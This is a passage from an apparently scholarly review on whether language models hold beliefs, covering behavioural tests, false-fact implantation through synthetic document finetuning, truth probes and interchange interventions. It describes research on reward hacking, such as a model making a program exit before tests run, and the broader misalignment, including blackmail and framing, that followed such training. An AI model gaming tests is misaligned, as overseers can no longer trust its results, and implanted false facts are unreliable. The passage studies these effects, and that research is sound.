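Dennett offered a position between these two in *Real Patterns* (1991). He proposed that a pattern in data is real if it allows a description of the data that is shorter than listing every item, even if the description gets a few items wrong. His main example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off according to a simple rule about their neighbours. Certain groups of five cells, called gliders, travel diagonally across the grid. Predicting that a glider will hit something in ten steps is far quicker than applying the rule to each cell in turn. Dennett thought that beliefs are real in much the same way, whether or not each one corresponds to a separate thing in the head.

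Futrell and Mahowald apply this idea to grammar. They think that linguistic theory can describe a real pattern in what people and language models do even if no circuit in either corresponds to a rule of the theory. In a commentary on their earlier article, Nefdt and Ladyman suggest that they may have the levels backwards, because in the Game of Life complicated patterns emerge from simple rules, whereas grammar is a tidy higher-level theory and the brain beneath it is untidy. Futrell and Mahowald respond that beliefs are a better comparison than gliders, which are patterns in the Game of Life. People believe that the moon is not made of cheese without ever having thought about it, so probably nothing in the head consistently corresponds to a belief, yet attributing beliefs to people is an excellent way to predict what they will do. In another commentary, Millière is sympathetic but thinks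 that they understate what mechanistic work could reveal about which algorithm a model uses. Futrell and Mahowald answer that they are enthusiastic about such work and only doubt that its results will be very clean.

The moon example shows that not every belief needs a stored state of its own, but it doesn't show that no belief has one. Most people have presumably stored the information that the moon is made of rock, and can work out the rest as soon as someone asks. A representationalist can say that a core of beliefs is stored and that we attribute the others because they follow easily from the core.

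Block's machine is also a problem for anyone who thinks that a real pattern is all there is to belief. The quickest way to predict what the machine will say is to treat it as Aunt Bertha, with her opinions and wishes, so it exhibits the pattern as well as she does. One could accept that the machine has beliefs, but that seems implausible. Or one could reply that no such machine could exist, and that any system of realistic size whose behaviour can be predicted this well from opinions and wishes must have compressed its knowledge into reusable form. That reply seems right, but it makes the pattern in the behaviour good evidence for internal organisation. Researchers then have reason to expect to find this organisation if they look, though it may be spread over many components.

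### How much structure a belief needs

The positions differ greatly in what it takes for a model to believe that the meeting is on Thursday. For Cappelen and Dever, it is enough that the model is observably the kind of thing that understands and answers. For a defender of real patterns, it is enough that attributing the belief predicts the model's behaviour well. Block would add that the replies must not come from a list. On Evans and Davies's view, a single state must lie behind the answer, the schedule and the deadline. The requirement that Ramsey, Stich and Garon find in everyday psychology is the most demanding, because this state must also be able to act, or fail to act, independently of the model's other beliefs.

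Even that requirement is about a causal role. The output of a single attention head could meet it, and so could a direction across thousands of activations or a pattern that overlaps with many others, provided that changing it has the right effects and leaves the rest unchanged. The arguments for inner organisation are not reasons to think that belief requires a particular circuit, but they are reasons to intervene inside the model as well as observe it, because a system with one state behind its judgements and a system with many could answer every test question identically. If altering some pattern of activations shifts the answer, the schedule and the deadline by a day, in conversations about catering and about parking, that is evidence of a common cause, even if nobody knows which attention heads read from the pattern.

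## What can be learned by changing what a model is told or trained on?

Evans required that a single state underlie many of a believer's judgements. That state is internal, but a tester can look for signs of it from outside. If one belief about the meeting produces the answer, the schedule and the deadline for the slides, the three should vary together, and someone who has seen only the schedule should be able to predict the other two. The tester can change what the model reads, or what it learns in training, and watch what it does. Neither method involves looking at activations, and the first works even on commercial models whose weights are secret.

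### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder (2026) turn this idea into a statistical test in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They ask whether a single number, z, inferred from some of a model's responses to a case, predicts its other responses to the same case. z lies between 0 and 1 and stands for the model's degree of belief in some yes-or-no fact.

They used 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first, the model reads a short profile of a patient from an American health survey, and the unknown fact is whether the patient has chronic kidney disease. In the second, it reads the transcript of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to work out who among them is secretly a werewolf, and the unknown fact is whether a particular player is one. In the third, it reads the materials of a social science experiment, and the unknown fact is whether the average outcome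 was higher in condition A than in condition B.

For each case, Smolin and Wilder requested sixteen outputs. Three express likelihood, as a numerical probability, a choice among five ranges, and a rating from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The other thirteen are decisions. One is whether to screen the patient (or the equivalent in the other domains). For the remaining twelve, the prompt sets the conditions for answering yes by giving a probability threshold, by stating how much worse one kind of mistake is than the other, or by offering a bet. Suppose a bet wins r points if the patient has the disease and loses one point otherwise. If z is the probability of disease, the bet's expected value is rz − (1 − z), which is positive when z is greater than 1/(r + 1). With r = 9, the model should therefore accept the bet in exactly the cases where it would screen if told to do so when the probability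 is at least 10%, or if told that missing a case is nine times as bad as screening a healthy patient. The experiment used values of r from 2 to 19, which correspond to thresholds from 33.3% down to 5%.

The model's decisions are somewhat random, so z predicts only how likely each one is:

logit Pr(a_j = 1 | z) = α_j + β_j · logit(z), with β_j > 0

Here a_j = 1 means that the language model outputs yes for decision j, and logit(p) is ln(p/(1 − p)), which maps probabilities between 0 and 1 onto the whole number line. The parameters α_j and β_j depend only on the decision, while z depends on the patient. The model is equally likely to output yes or no when logit(z) = −α_j/β_j, so this point is its effective threshold, and β_j measures how sharply it switches there. If the threshold is 10% and β_j is 3, for example, the model outputs yes about 80% of the time when z is 15% and about 10% of the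 time when z is 5%. The statistical model also includes a separate assumption that the probabilities the language model reports vary around z, which puts z on the same scale as ordinary probabilities.

Requiring β_j to be positive makes the relationship monotone, meaning that a higher z always makes a yes more likely. Without some such restriction, passing the test would not be evidence of belief. One real number can encode any amount of information in its digits, so a flexible enough formula could recover all sixteen outputs from a z that had nothing to do with belief. Decision theory also supports the restriction, since an agent that roughly maximises expected utility will choose in this monotone way. Smolin and Wilder tried replacing the formula with a more flexible curve and adding a second hidden number, but neither detectably improved the predictions.

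They fitted the formula on some cases and tested it on others. In the test cases, they inferred z from the three likelihood answers and used it to predict the thirteen decisions, or inferred z from the decisions and used it to predict the likelihood answers. They measured success partly by concordance, which is roughly how often the predictions put two cases in the right order (guessing would score 0.5). For highly capable models, concordance was between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions explained 60 to 90% of the variance in responses (R²). Both measures were much lower for weaker models.

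A harder test asked whether the predictions transfer. Smolin and Wilder replaced the separate α_j and β_j with a single pair for all decisions, and measured z against the threshold τ_j that the instructions implied:

logit Pr(a_j = 1 | z) = α + β · [logit(z) − logit(τ_j)]

They fitted this on two of the three ways of framing a decision and tested it on the third. They then did the same with the three domains, and also held out a framing and a domain together. For the most capable models, concordance was close to 1 and R² was roughly 0.6 to 0.8. Weaker models again did worse, partly because the framing affected them. These models often required a higher probability to accept a bet than to follow an equivalent threshold, whereas the strongest models treated the two largely alike.

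For an interpretationist, this is direct evidence of belief, since attributing a degree of belief predicts what the model will do in new circumstances. Smolin and Wilder say only that "belief" is a useful abstraction for predicting what capable models will do. They leave open whether such models really have beliefs and whether belief requires a particular kind of internal state. They accept that a sceptic could grant all their results and still deny that the models believe anything.

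The sceptic has a reasonable case, because an ordinary risk calculator with a threshold for its score would do very well on the kidney patients, and few people think calculators have beliefs. All sixteen outputs concern how likely one proposition is or whether to act on it, and none requires the model to combine the proposition with other information it has, as it must to work out when the slides are due.

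It is also unclear whether the belief belongs to the model or to a single run of it. The model rereads the profile for each prompt, and its reasoning may differ each time. To measure the effect of these differences, Smolin and Wilder took 30 cases per domain, had two models write five passages of reasoning about each case, and then asked for a probability five times after each passage. About half of the variation in the answers to a given case came from differences between the passages. An estimate can therefore belong partly to the model and partly to one run, much as a belief about the meeting lasts only as long as the conversation.

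### Implanting a false fact

To study distant inferences, a tester can give a model a belief whose consequences are easy to recognise. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) did this in *Believe It or Not* with false facts, such as that people normally bake cakes at 450°F (the usual figure is 350°F). They first wrote several paragraphs describing a world in which the fact was true. A language model then generated textbooks, news articles and other documents that fitted the description. The researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 of these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. They compared this method, called synthetic document finetuning, with putting the fact in a persuasive prompt and with AlphaEdit, which makes targeted changes to the weights.

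The 24 implanted facts varied in plausibility. Some concerned events after the model's training data ended, so that data gave no reason to doubt them. Others were false versions of events that the data covered. The rest were technical errors, some subtle, such as that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air, and some blatant, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

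To test generality, the researchers gave the models tasks where the false fact was relevant. They asked for smart oven code, safety rules for a commercial bakery, and a rough estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget. The budget depends on how hot the ovens run and how long they last, so a model could not estimate it just by repeating "450°F". The prompted models and those trained on documents usually gave responses consistent with the false fact, though less often when the fact was blatantly wrong. The models edited with AlphaEdit mostly failed.

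When challenged, the prompted models often abandoned the false fact, while the trained ones mostly kept to it. In one test, the researchers told the model that its training had included something false and asked it to answer from common sense and first principles. In another, they asked it to find the mistakes in a text that assumed the false fact. In a third, a second language model argued against the fact over four turns. The trained models often tried to persuade their opponent, citing details from the invented world. Longer reasoning made little difference in a separate experiment with Qwen3-32B. The blatant errors were again an exception. A model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but correctly called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

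However, a model can hold out against a challenge without believing what it says. Someone who believes a falsehood should give it up when shown good enough evidence, and a model that never does so might only be repeating what it was trained to say. A useful test is whether the model defends the baking temperature about as firmly as it defends a similarly obscure true fact that it learned in the ordinary way.

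Slocum and colleagues also trained a probe on the models' activations for general-knowledge statements, half true and half false, and applied it to the implanted facts. In most cases the probe classified the implanted fact as true and the fact it replaced as false. This happened with prompted models too, although those models gave up the false fact easily. So a "true" reading from this probe does not show whether a model holds a belief firmly or would easily give it up.

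In a second, stricter measurement, they implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in a smaller model, added 20 facts that they had not implanted, and trained probes specifically to tell the true from the false. They tested each probe on a subject left out of its training. The probes caught most of the false facts, but missed all those about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. Slocum and colleagues point out that a probe's success doesn't necessarily mean the model disbelieves the fact. For example, the synthetic documents contained more expressions of surprise than ordinary web text, and the probes may have picked up traces of that.

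### Beliefs and later learning

What people believe also affects what they learn from experience. Someone who looks up an answer in an exam she thinks is open-book learns nothing bad about herself. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, tested whether a view implanted in a model similarly affects its later training. The view was about reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored, for instance by making a program exit before the tests run. Models that learn to do this sometimes become misaligned much more broadly, presumably because the text they first trained on associates cheating with other bad behaviour. Earlier researchers found they could prevent this by telling the model during training that the hacking was acceptable. If a model already believed that, it might not need to be told.

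Jose and Stastny trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a helpful way for developers to find and fix weaknesses. The model then passed tests much like those of Slocum and colleagues by expressing the view when asked, applying it in related contexts and defending it in debate. It also judged its own hacks more favourably. The researchers then trained it on programming problems with faulty tests, using reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. If the implanted view had the same effect as the instruction, the model should have learned to hack without becoming misaligned in other ways.

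Models trained on the documents became more misaligned than models that had never seen them. Jose and Stastny averaged ten measures, including whether the model would use blackmail or frame a colleague. The models trained on the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55, and the others scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Models that had received the instruction during reinforcement learning scored about the same as models that never hacked.

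Jose and Stastny also ran a version in which the documents said that reward hackers prefer consequentialist answers to ethical questions, a link the original model had shown no sign of making. After the same reinforcement learning, this model gave many more consequentialist answers. They conclude that, at the scale they used, synthetic documents can create a new association that shapes later learning but cannot reliably override an old one.

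The instruction made a difference, so information that the model has about hacking can affect what it learns from the same training. This counts against the objection that even a genuine belief might make no difference because reinforcement learning adjusts weights according to scores, regardless of what the model believes. A better reason for caution is that the experiment used one model and one set of problems, and that the documents raised the score on one misalignment measure even before the reinforcement learning. The view was also about what is acceptable, whereas Slocum and colleagues had implanted isolated factual claims. Still, this model passed every question-and-answer test for a belief but did not show an effect that a functionalist could reasonably include in the belief's role.

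### Belief or acceptance?

A prompted model that uses 450°F in its recipes but drops the figure when challenged may, like the defence lawyer, have accepted something without believing it. Bratman (1992) argues in *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context* that acceptance guides much of what we do, and that what we accept in a context can leave out some of what we believe. He distinguishes accepting something from merely supposing it or pretending it is true.

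Suppose the user had written, "Nobody has confirmed it yet, but let's plan on Thursday." A helpful model would schedule the meeting for Thursday, just as it would if it believed the announcement. A tester can check whether the model believes the meeting is on Thursday or is only planning on it by varying the stakes and the evidence one at a time. The user could change only the stakes by asking whether to buy a non-refundable plane ticket for the meeting, or only the evidence by forwarding a note in which the organiser says Tuesday still looks more likely.

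It would be a mistake to conclude that the model only accepted Thursday because it advises against buying the ticket. Someone whose degree of belief in Thursday is a steady 80% should write Thursday in a calendar, where mistakes cost little, and should also refuse to risk an expensive ticket on it. When the stakes are low, degrees of belief may not show in behaviour at all. *Probabilistic Inference and Probabilistic Reasoning* (2013) gives the example that, if nobody can face stakes of more than 10 to 1, probabilities above 0.9 lead to the same behaviour as certainty. The tester therefore needs to ask for a probability as well as a plan, and to check whether each of them moves:

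| What changes | Stated probability | Plan | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stakes only | Stays the same | Changes where the payoffs say it should | A steady degree of belief |
| Stakes only | Changes | Changes | The stakes are affecting the estimate, which suggests something other than belief |
| Evidence only | Changes | Changes to match | A belief that guides the plan |
| Evidence only | Changes | Stays the same | Acceptance, if the model has reason to keep to the plan |

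The last row would fit the lawyer if she became convinced that her client was guilty and went on arguing as before.

Smolin and Wilder's experiment comes close to the first half of this test, because it changes the payoffs of the bets while keeping the patient's profile fixed. Since a single z accounts for a capable model's decisions at all the payoffs, those models mostly belong in the first row. But the payoffs were only points, and the evidence varied only between patients. A tester could complete the experiment by changing one line of a profile, such as whether the patient has diabetes, and checking that all sixteen outputs shift to match.

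Stated probabilities can also change for reasons unrelated to stakes or evidence. In an experiment in *Reasoning Shift* (2026), models rated their confidence in pieces of unfinished reasoning. On average, they rated the same reasoning higher when it had additional context around it than in the baseline setup. A tester who mentions a plane ticket should therefore also try adding irrelevant text of about the same length, to check whether any extra text would have the same effect.

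### The case for studying behaviour first

Friedman and Duede's worry that researchers using a probe could mistake acceptance for belief is part of their broader case for behavioural tests. They add that some philosophers think a person's beliefs are fragmented, with different situations bringing out different beliefs. If so, even a genuine believer might use a law in calculations and reject it in criticism, as the model did with the inverse cube law, and researchers who tested only one kind of situation would miss this.

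They borrow part of their argument from neuroscience. In *Neuroscience Needs Behavior* (2017), Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues criticised their field for concentrating on neural circuits, which new techniques had made much easier to record and manipulate. They doubted that anyone who studied an ostrich feather in isolation would discover that flight exists. They thought it better to start from the fact that birds fly, notice that birds do it by flapping their wings, and then ask what feathers contribute. In their view, researchers should study components together with how the whole system is organised and how it behaves in its environment.

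Friedman and Duede treat a language model's environment as a conversation. A tester can vary it mainly by changing the model's training or standing instructions, the kind of request, the tools the model can use, or how much of the earlier conversation it can still access. In the meeting example, the tester could ask about the day directly, ask for help with a joke about it, give the model access to a calendar, or wait until fifty messages later.

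Friedman and Duede give the example of an experiment by Geng and colleagues (2025), who asked models for their views, such as whether governments should ban single-use plastics, and gave them a related choice, such as between disposable and reusable cutlery. The models then took part in debates, faced attempts at persuasion or read about the subject. When the researchers repeated the questions, both the stated views and the choices had shifted significantly. Friedman and Duede note that one can report this result without saying that the models believe anything, and that it is useful to anyone deploying models in long conversations. Someone studying belief would also need to know why the views shifted, because a believer should respond to the evidence in a good argument, but a model that gives in to persistence is responding to pressure.

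Friedman and Duede also ask that tests be severe, a requirement they take from the philosopher Deborah Mayo. A test of a hypothesis is severe if the system would almost certainly fail it when the hypothesis is false. By this standard, asking a model for a recipe is a poor test of whether it believes the false baking temperature, because a model that had merely accepted the figure would also use it. Telling the model to set aside its training and answer from first principles is a more severe test, since the prompted models often failed it.

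Krakauer and colleagues' argument is a good reason to start with behaviour, but it doesn't show that behaviour will always be enough, and the requirement that tests be severe may show that it won't. Block's lookup table would pass any test of this kind that its makers had planned for, and less exotic systems can also pose problems.

### Role-play and training to the test

A model playing a role will use a false fact in tasks, draw inferences from it and perhaps defend it in an argument, because the character would. Telling the model to drop the role will not always reveal that it is playing one, since the role may include ignoring such instructions.

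Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, faced this problem when they tried to make a single model believe any fact placed between certain tags in its prompt. They trained Qwen3-8B on synthetic documents about thousands of false facts, putting each document's fact in the tags before it, and then gave the model facts it had not been trained on. An untrained model sometimes goes along with such a fact, but usually mentions where it came from. In one comparison, it acted on the fact in 30% of its responses, but only 8% of its responses did so without citing the prompt. A model that accepts the fact only for the sake of the conversation would be expected to cite the prompt. Sutradhar and Roger therefore counted a response as showing belief only if the model acted on the fact and did not mention the prompt or the tags, even in its written reasoning.

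On simple questions, the share of such responses rose from 9% in the original model to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000. The model still backed down under repeated challenge more often than models trained on documents about the single fact. Sutradhar and Roger then used reinforcement learning to reward it for acting on the fact without mentioning the prompt. Its scores improved further and, on some tests, matched those of the single-fact models. But the reward was very close to the measure of belief, and they acknowledge that the model may simply have learned not to mention the tags. Such mentions had helped to separate belief from acceptance, but their absence became much less informative once the researchers trained the model to avoid them.

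Because of this, they also examined the models' activations with the Jacobian lens, a method that translates activations partway through the network into words that those activations make the model more likely to produce. When the original model repeated a false fact, its activations pointed towards words such as "false" and "wrong" much more than they did without a false fact. The trained models' activations pointed towards these words no more for a false fact than for a true one. This is some evidence that the trained models were not registering the fact as false while asserting it. It is weaker evidence that they believed it, because someone absorbed in a story may not be thinking "this is false" either. Sutradhar and Roger measured only behaviour for facts about the model's own situation, such as whether it is being tested, and do not claim that the model believed those facts.

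### Several beliefs that fit the same behaviour

Even a model that plays no part and has had no training on the test poses a further problem. Because actions depend on desires as well as beliefs, different combinations of the two can lead to the same behaviour. Smolin and Wilder's formula gives a precise example. Ignore the reported probabilities for a moment and consider only the decisions. Choose any number m, add it to logit(z) for every patient, and subtract β_j · m from each α_j. The two changes cancel:

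(α_j − β_j · m) + β_j · (logit(z) + m) = α_j + β_j · logit(z)

The probability of every decision stays the same. If m is ln 4, a patient's z of 20% becomes 50%, and a threshold of 10% becomes about 31%. So a model that thinks disease unlikely but is quick to recommend screening makes the same decisions as one that thinks disease fairly likely but is slower to recommend it, and observing more decisions of this kind would not distinguish the two.

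Smolin and Wilder choose between such interpretations using the probabilities that the model reports, which is reasonable if it reports its own estimates. One could also assume that the model applies the thresholds in its instructions. For the strongest models, the two assumptions give nearly the same result, which would be quite a coincidence if both were wrong. For weaker models they often conflict, and then the decisions show which patients the model considers more likely to be ill, but not how likely.

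The content of a belief can be uncertain in the same way. A model that screens the right patients might believe that they have kidney disease, or that a doctor would say so. Friedman and Duede point out that a probe meant to detect truth could be detecting what experts generally believe, and tests of behaviour have the same problem. A tester can separate these two possibilities by finding a case in which the doctors are known to be mistaken, but will then have another pair to separate, such as what is true and what the best-informed doctors would say.

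Philosophers have long asked whether this process ever ends. W. V. O. Quine argued that incompatible translations of a language could fit everything its speakers do, and Davidson's view that incompatible interpretations can do equally well grew out of that argument. *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, a conference abstract, applies the point to AI systems and to Chalmers's thought logging. If several incompatible sets of attitudes satisfy every constraint equally well, there is no single correct log, and what a log contains will depend partly on the interpreter's choices. The abstract concludes that we must either give up interpretationism or find stricter constraints.

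In practice, a tester can usually distinguish the interpretations that matter most. For example, "the meeting is on Thursday" and "the user wants me to say Thursday" lead to different predictions when the user has a reason to want the wrong day. Someone who thinks that beliefs are internal states, as representationalists do, can also use a stricter constraint. Two networks could behave identically but differ inside, and on that view the difference may settle which of them has the belief.

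## What can be learned by changing a model's internal states?

Researchers who have a model's weights can look for differences that don't show in its behaviour. They can also change one internal state, leave everything else alone and run the same conversation again, which is almost impossible with a person. To test a belief about the meeting this way, they first have to find a state worth changing.

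### Four conditions on a belief representation

Herrmann and Levinstein think that the better a state meets their four conditions, the more helpful it is to treat that state as a belief.

Accuracy requires a probe's readings of the state to be mostly true on subjects where the model should be able to answer correctly. Testers should start with easy, settled questions, just as someone interpreting an unknown language starts with whether it is raining. Coherence requires the readings to fit together. If the state marks "the cup is to the right of the dog" as true, it should do the same for "the dog is to the left of the cup", and it should handle "and", "or" and "not". Uniformity requires the same method of reading to work across subjects, so that a probe trained on statements about cities also works on statements about numbers. Use requires the model to draw on the state, as one would draw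 on a belief, when working out what to write.

A tester can use a probe to check the first three conditions. For accuracy, the tester compares the probe's readings with the facts. Testing coherence doesn't require knowing the facts. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but the readings should not mark both "even" and "odd" as true. For uniformity, the tester applies the probe to a topic left out of its training.

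A probe can't test the fourth condition, because it is a separate program and the information it finds may not affect what the model does. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein illustrate this with Othello-GPT, a small language model that Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Nobody gave the model the rules or described the board, but it learned to produce mostly legal moves. Probes used its activations to classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. But even if the activations recorded only the list of moves, a powerful enough probe could have learned the rules during its own training and worked out the board from the moves.

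Researchers edit a model's activations to test whether it uses the information they have found with probes. In Goldstein and Levinstein's simplified version, researchers have used a probe to find a number that is 1 when a square is black, 0 when it is empty and −1 when it is white. They change the number from 1 to −1 and check whether the model now predicts moves consistent with a white square. When Li and colleagues made similar edits to the real model, its predictions changed as expected, so it was using the representation of the board that they had found with probes.

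Testing whether a model uses a representation is harder for beliefs than for squares on a board, because what a model does with a belief also depends on its goals, such as whether it is trying to inform or deceive the user. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest testing decisions where the goal is obvious. In their example, it is raining, you don't want to get wet, and you can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. The tester pushes the model's activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity. If the model then recommends the newspaper, that is some evidence that it had been using this state as a belief.

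### The search for a truth direction

The umbrella test assumes that there is a direction in which to push the model's activations. Much of the research on belief in language models has searched for a truth direction, a direction in activation space along which true and false statements separate. The main results up to 2024 came from models that newer ones have since replaced, and several of these results corrected the one before.

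In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained a classifier to predict from a model's activations whether statements such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly" were true. It was accurate on statements it had not seen. Levinstein and Herrmann noticed that the data contained no negations and added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". Accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, depending on the layer and the training method; guessing would give about 50%. Training on some other negated sentences did not solve the problem. The classifier had found a feature that correlated with truth in affirmative sentences but not in negated ones.

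Burns and colleagues (2022) had tried to do without known answers. They looked for a coherent reading, one that gave a statement and its negation opposite verdicts. Levinstein and Herrmann found this method fragile too, and they think this is because coherence is too easy to satisfy. For example, what most Westerners believe is also roughly coherent, so a probe could pass by tracking that instead. Accuracy has a similar weakness, because when questions have settled answers, nearly every true statement is also easy to check online and accepted by scientists.

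Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, added an intervention. They computed a direction as the difference between the average activations for true statements and for false ones. They then asked a model whether a statement such as "Paris is in France" was true or false, and shifted its activations along this direction while it processed the statement. The shift could make the model treat true statements as false and false ones as true. This is evidence that the model uses the direction, which the earlier studies lacked. But the direction seemed to differ even between affirmative and negated statements about the same cities, and one explanation they considered was that models have no single truth feature.

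Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, proposed that two directions are involved. In simplified form, the activation for a statement is

h ≈ m + τ·g + τ·p·q

Here m is the average activation for the topic, τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The vector g is a general truth direction. The vector q also separates true from false, but in the opposite direction for negated statements.

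This would explain why the earlier probes failed. Among affirmative statements, true and false ones differ by 2(g + q), so a probe that sees only these will use the direction g + q. Measured from the topic's average, its score for a negated statement is

(g + q) · τ(g − q) = τ(|g|² − |q|²)

If g and q are equally long, the score is zero whether the statement is true or false, so the probe does no better than chance. If q is longer, the probe labels true negated statements as false and false ones as true. Training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements cancels q and leaves g.

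A direction that also works on negated sentences does better on coherence and uniformity, but sentences vary in other ways too. Herrmann and Levinstein (2025) still count the differences that Marks and Tegmark found as weak evidence against uniformity. They add that a better theory of where to look might restore uniformity. For example, probes for sentences built with "and" and "or" work better at later layers, perhaps because the model evaluates the parts first. A method that accounted for this could be uniform even though it read different sentences at different layers.

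More recent evidence about generalisation is mixed. Slocum and colleagues trained a truth probe on general knowledge, and it carried over to most of the facts they had implanted, but it could not distinguish facts that a model held firmly from those it would soon give up. In the 2026 version of their paper, Goldstein and Levinstein consider the stricter requirement that a model systematically tag sentences as true or false and use the tags to decide what to write. They say we don't yet have a full answer on whether models do this.

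The evidence of use is also narrow. Marks and Tegmark's edits changed how a model classified statements as true or false, which is only one of the many effects of a belief. The umbrella test would be more informative because the model has to act on the information, but the tester still needs to predict a particular mistake. A large enough push in almost any direction will make a model perform worse, so a model that recommends the apple after the edit may simply be damaged.

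### Swapping states between two inputs

Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed a method for making more exact predictions. The tester writes a simple algorithm that the network might be following, picks one of the algorithm's variables and finds a state in the network that might play that variable's role. An interchange intervention replaces this state with the one the network computed on a different input. The algorithm predicts what the output should then be.

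A standard example is the hierarchical equality task. The network receives four objects, a, b, c and d. It should output "yes" if the two pairs match in the sense that both contain equal objects or both contain different ones, and "no" otherwise. An obvious algorithm is:

- P is 1 if a = b, and 0 otherwise.
- Q is 1 if c = d, and 0 otherwise.
- The output is "yes" if P = Q, and "no" otherwise.

A network could get every answer right without computing anything that corresponds to P, for instance by memorising all the combinations. To test whether some part of its activations, h, plays the role of P, the tester proceeds as follows:

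1. Choose a base input, such as (star, star, circle, square). Here P = 1 and Q = 0, so the answer is "no".
2. Choose a source input, such as (moon, cross, heart, heart). Here P = 0 and Q = 1, so the answer is again "no".
3. Work out what the algorithm would output on the base input if P had its value from the source input. Then P = 0 and Q = 0, which match, so the prediction is "yes".
4. Run the network on the source input and record h.
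5. Run the network on the base input, but replace h with the recorded values and let the later layers continue from there.
6. Check whether the network outputs "yes".

Without an intervention, the network outputs "no" for both inputs, so a "yes" after one can't be a copy of either answer. The "yes" suggests that h carried information about whether the first pair was equal, and that later layers combined this with what they had computed about the second pair.

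The tester repeats this for many pairs of inputs. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps after which the network agrees with the algorithm:

IIA = (1/N) · Σ 1[ Network(bᵢ, with h from sᵢ) = Algorithm(bᵢ, with P from sᵢ) ]

N is the number of swaps, bᵢ and sᵢ are the base and source inputs of the i-th swap, and 1[…] is 1 when the two outputs are the same and 0 when they differ.

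Suppose there are 200 swaps. In 100 of them, P has the same value in the base and the source, so the output should stay the same, and in the other 100 it should flip. If the network gives the predicted output in 96 of the first group and 84 of the second, IIA is (96 + 84)/200 = 90%. For comparison, a useless state can have an IIA of 50%. If h had no effect on the output, a network that is otherwise perfect would get the first group right and the second wrong, for an IIA of 50%. If h contained everything about the input, the network would repeat its answer to the source, which agrees with the algorithm only when Q is the same in both inputs. If Q is the same in half of the pairs, IIA is again 50%. Reporting accuracy on the flips separately (84% here) is therefore useful.

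If swaps for P, for Q and for both always gave the predicted output, the algorithm would be a causal abstraction of the network, meaning that intervening on the algorithm has the same effect as the corresponding intervention on the network. The algorithm does not specify how the network compares two objects, so quite different networks could pass this test. IIA therefore measures whether a state plays a specified role, regardless of the mechanism that implements it.

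### Learning which part to swap

The procedure assumes that the tester knows where to find h. One could try swapping each unit of the network in turn, but networks often spread a variable over many units and use each unit for several variables. Suppose, for example, that a layer has two units with activations x = P + Q and y = P − Q. For the inputs above:

| | P | Q | x | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
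| Base | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Source | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Swap x only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Swap y only | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Swap x + y, keep x − y | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The sum of units x and y is always 2P, and swapping this sum while keeping the difference x − y fixed changes P alone, as the test requires. Swapping only x does nothing, and swapping only y changes both variables, so someone who tried only single units would conclude that the network doesn't represent P.

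Distributed alignment search, which Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced in 2023, finds such combinations automatically. It looks for a set of perpendicular directions, stored as the rows of a matrix R, and swaps only the part of the activation that lies along them:

h_new = h_base + RᵀR(h_source − h_base)

In the example, R is the single row (1, 1)/√2. The source minus the base is (0, −2), its part along R is (−1, −1), and adding this to the base gives (0, 0), as in the table. The search starts with arbitrary directions. It makes swaps, compares the network's outputs with the algorithm's predictions, and adjusts R to reduce the disagreement, keeping the network's weights fixed. The tester then measures IIA on input pairs that the search did not use. On the equality task, the method found good alignments that a search over individual units missed.

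R is a simple kind of alignment map, the function that matches parts of the activations to variables. Because the search adjusts this map until the swaps succeed, a high IIA partly reflects how extensive the search was. Researchers have since proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, a search that allows maps of any complexity can always succeed.

The method applies to the meeting example if the algorithm has a variable for the day. The base input is the announcement about Thursday, and the source is the same announcement with "Friday". After the swap, the model should answer "Friday", schedule the meeting for Friday and make the slides due on Thursday. A good way to guard against a search that finds a match too easily would be to learn R using only the answers to "Which day is the meeting?" and then test whether the same swap moves the deadline for the slides. R would not have been trained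 to move the deadline, so success would be much better evidence of the common cause that Evans required.

### Starting from a role

In the equality task, the tester can write down the whole algorithm. Nobody can do this for belief, but a tester can start with a partial description of a role and look for states that fill it. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), at the AI company Anthropic, did this with a role from neuroscience in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. According to global workspace theory, the brain runs many specialised processes in parallel, mostly unconsciously. Information becomes available for speech and deliberate reasoning when it enters a small shared "workspace" that the other processes can read. The researchers looked for states that play this role in Anthropic's Claude models. They took no position on whether Claude has experiences.

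Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, lists five criteria:

- The model can report these states when someone asks what it is thinking about.
- It can bring them about on request, for example when told to concentrate on something.
- It uses them for the intermediate steps of its reasoning.
- One such state can serve many different tasks.
- Most of what the model does, such as writing grammatically, doesn't depend on them.

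Gurnee and colleagues searched only for states that met the first criterion and then tested whether the same states met the others. They used the Jacobian lens, the method that Sutradhar and Roger also used. At each layer, they calculated how a small change in the activations would affect the final layer, at the same token and at all later ones, and averaged this over a thousand prompts:

J = average of ∂h_final(t′)/∂h(t), for t′ ≥ t

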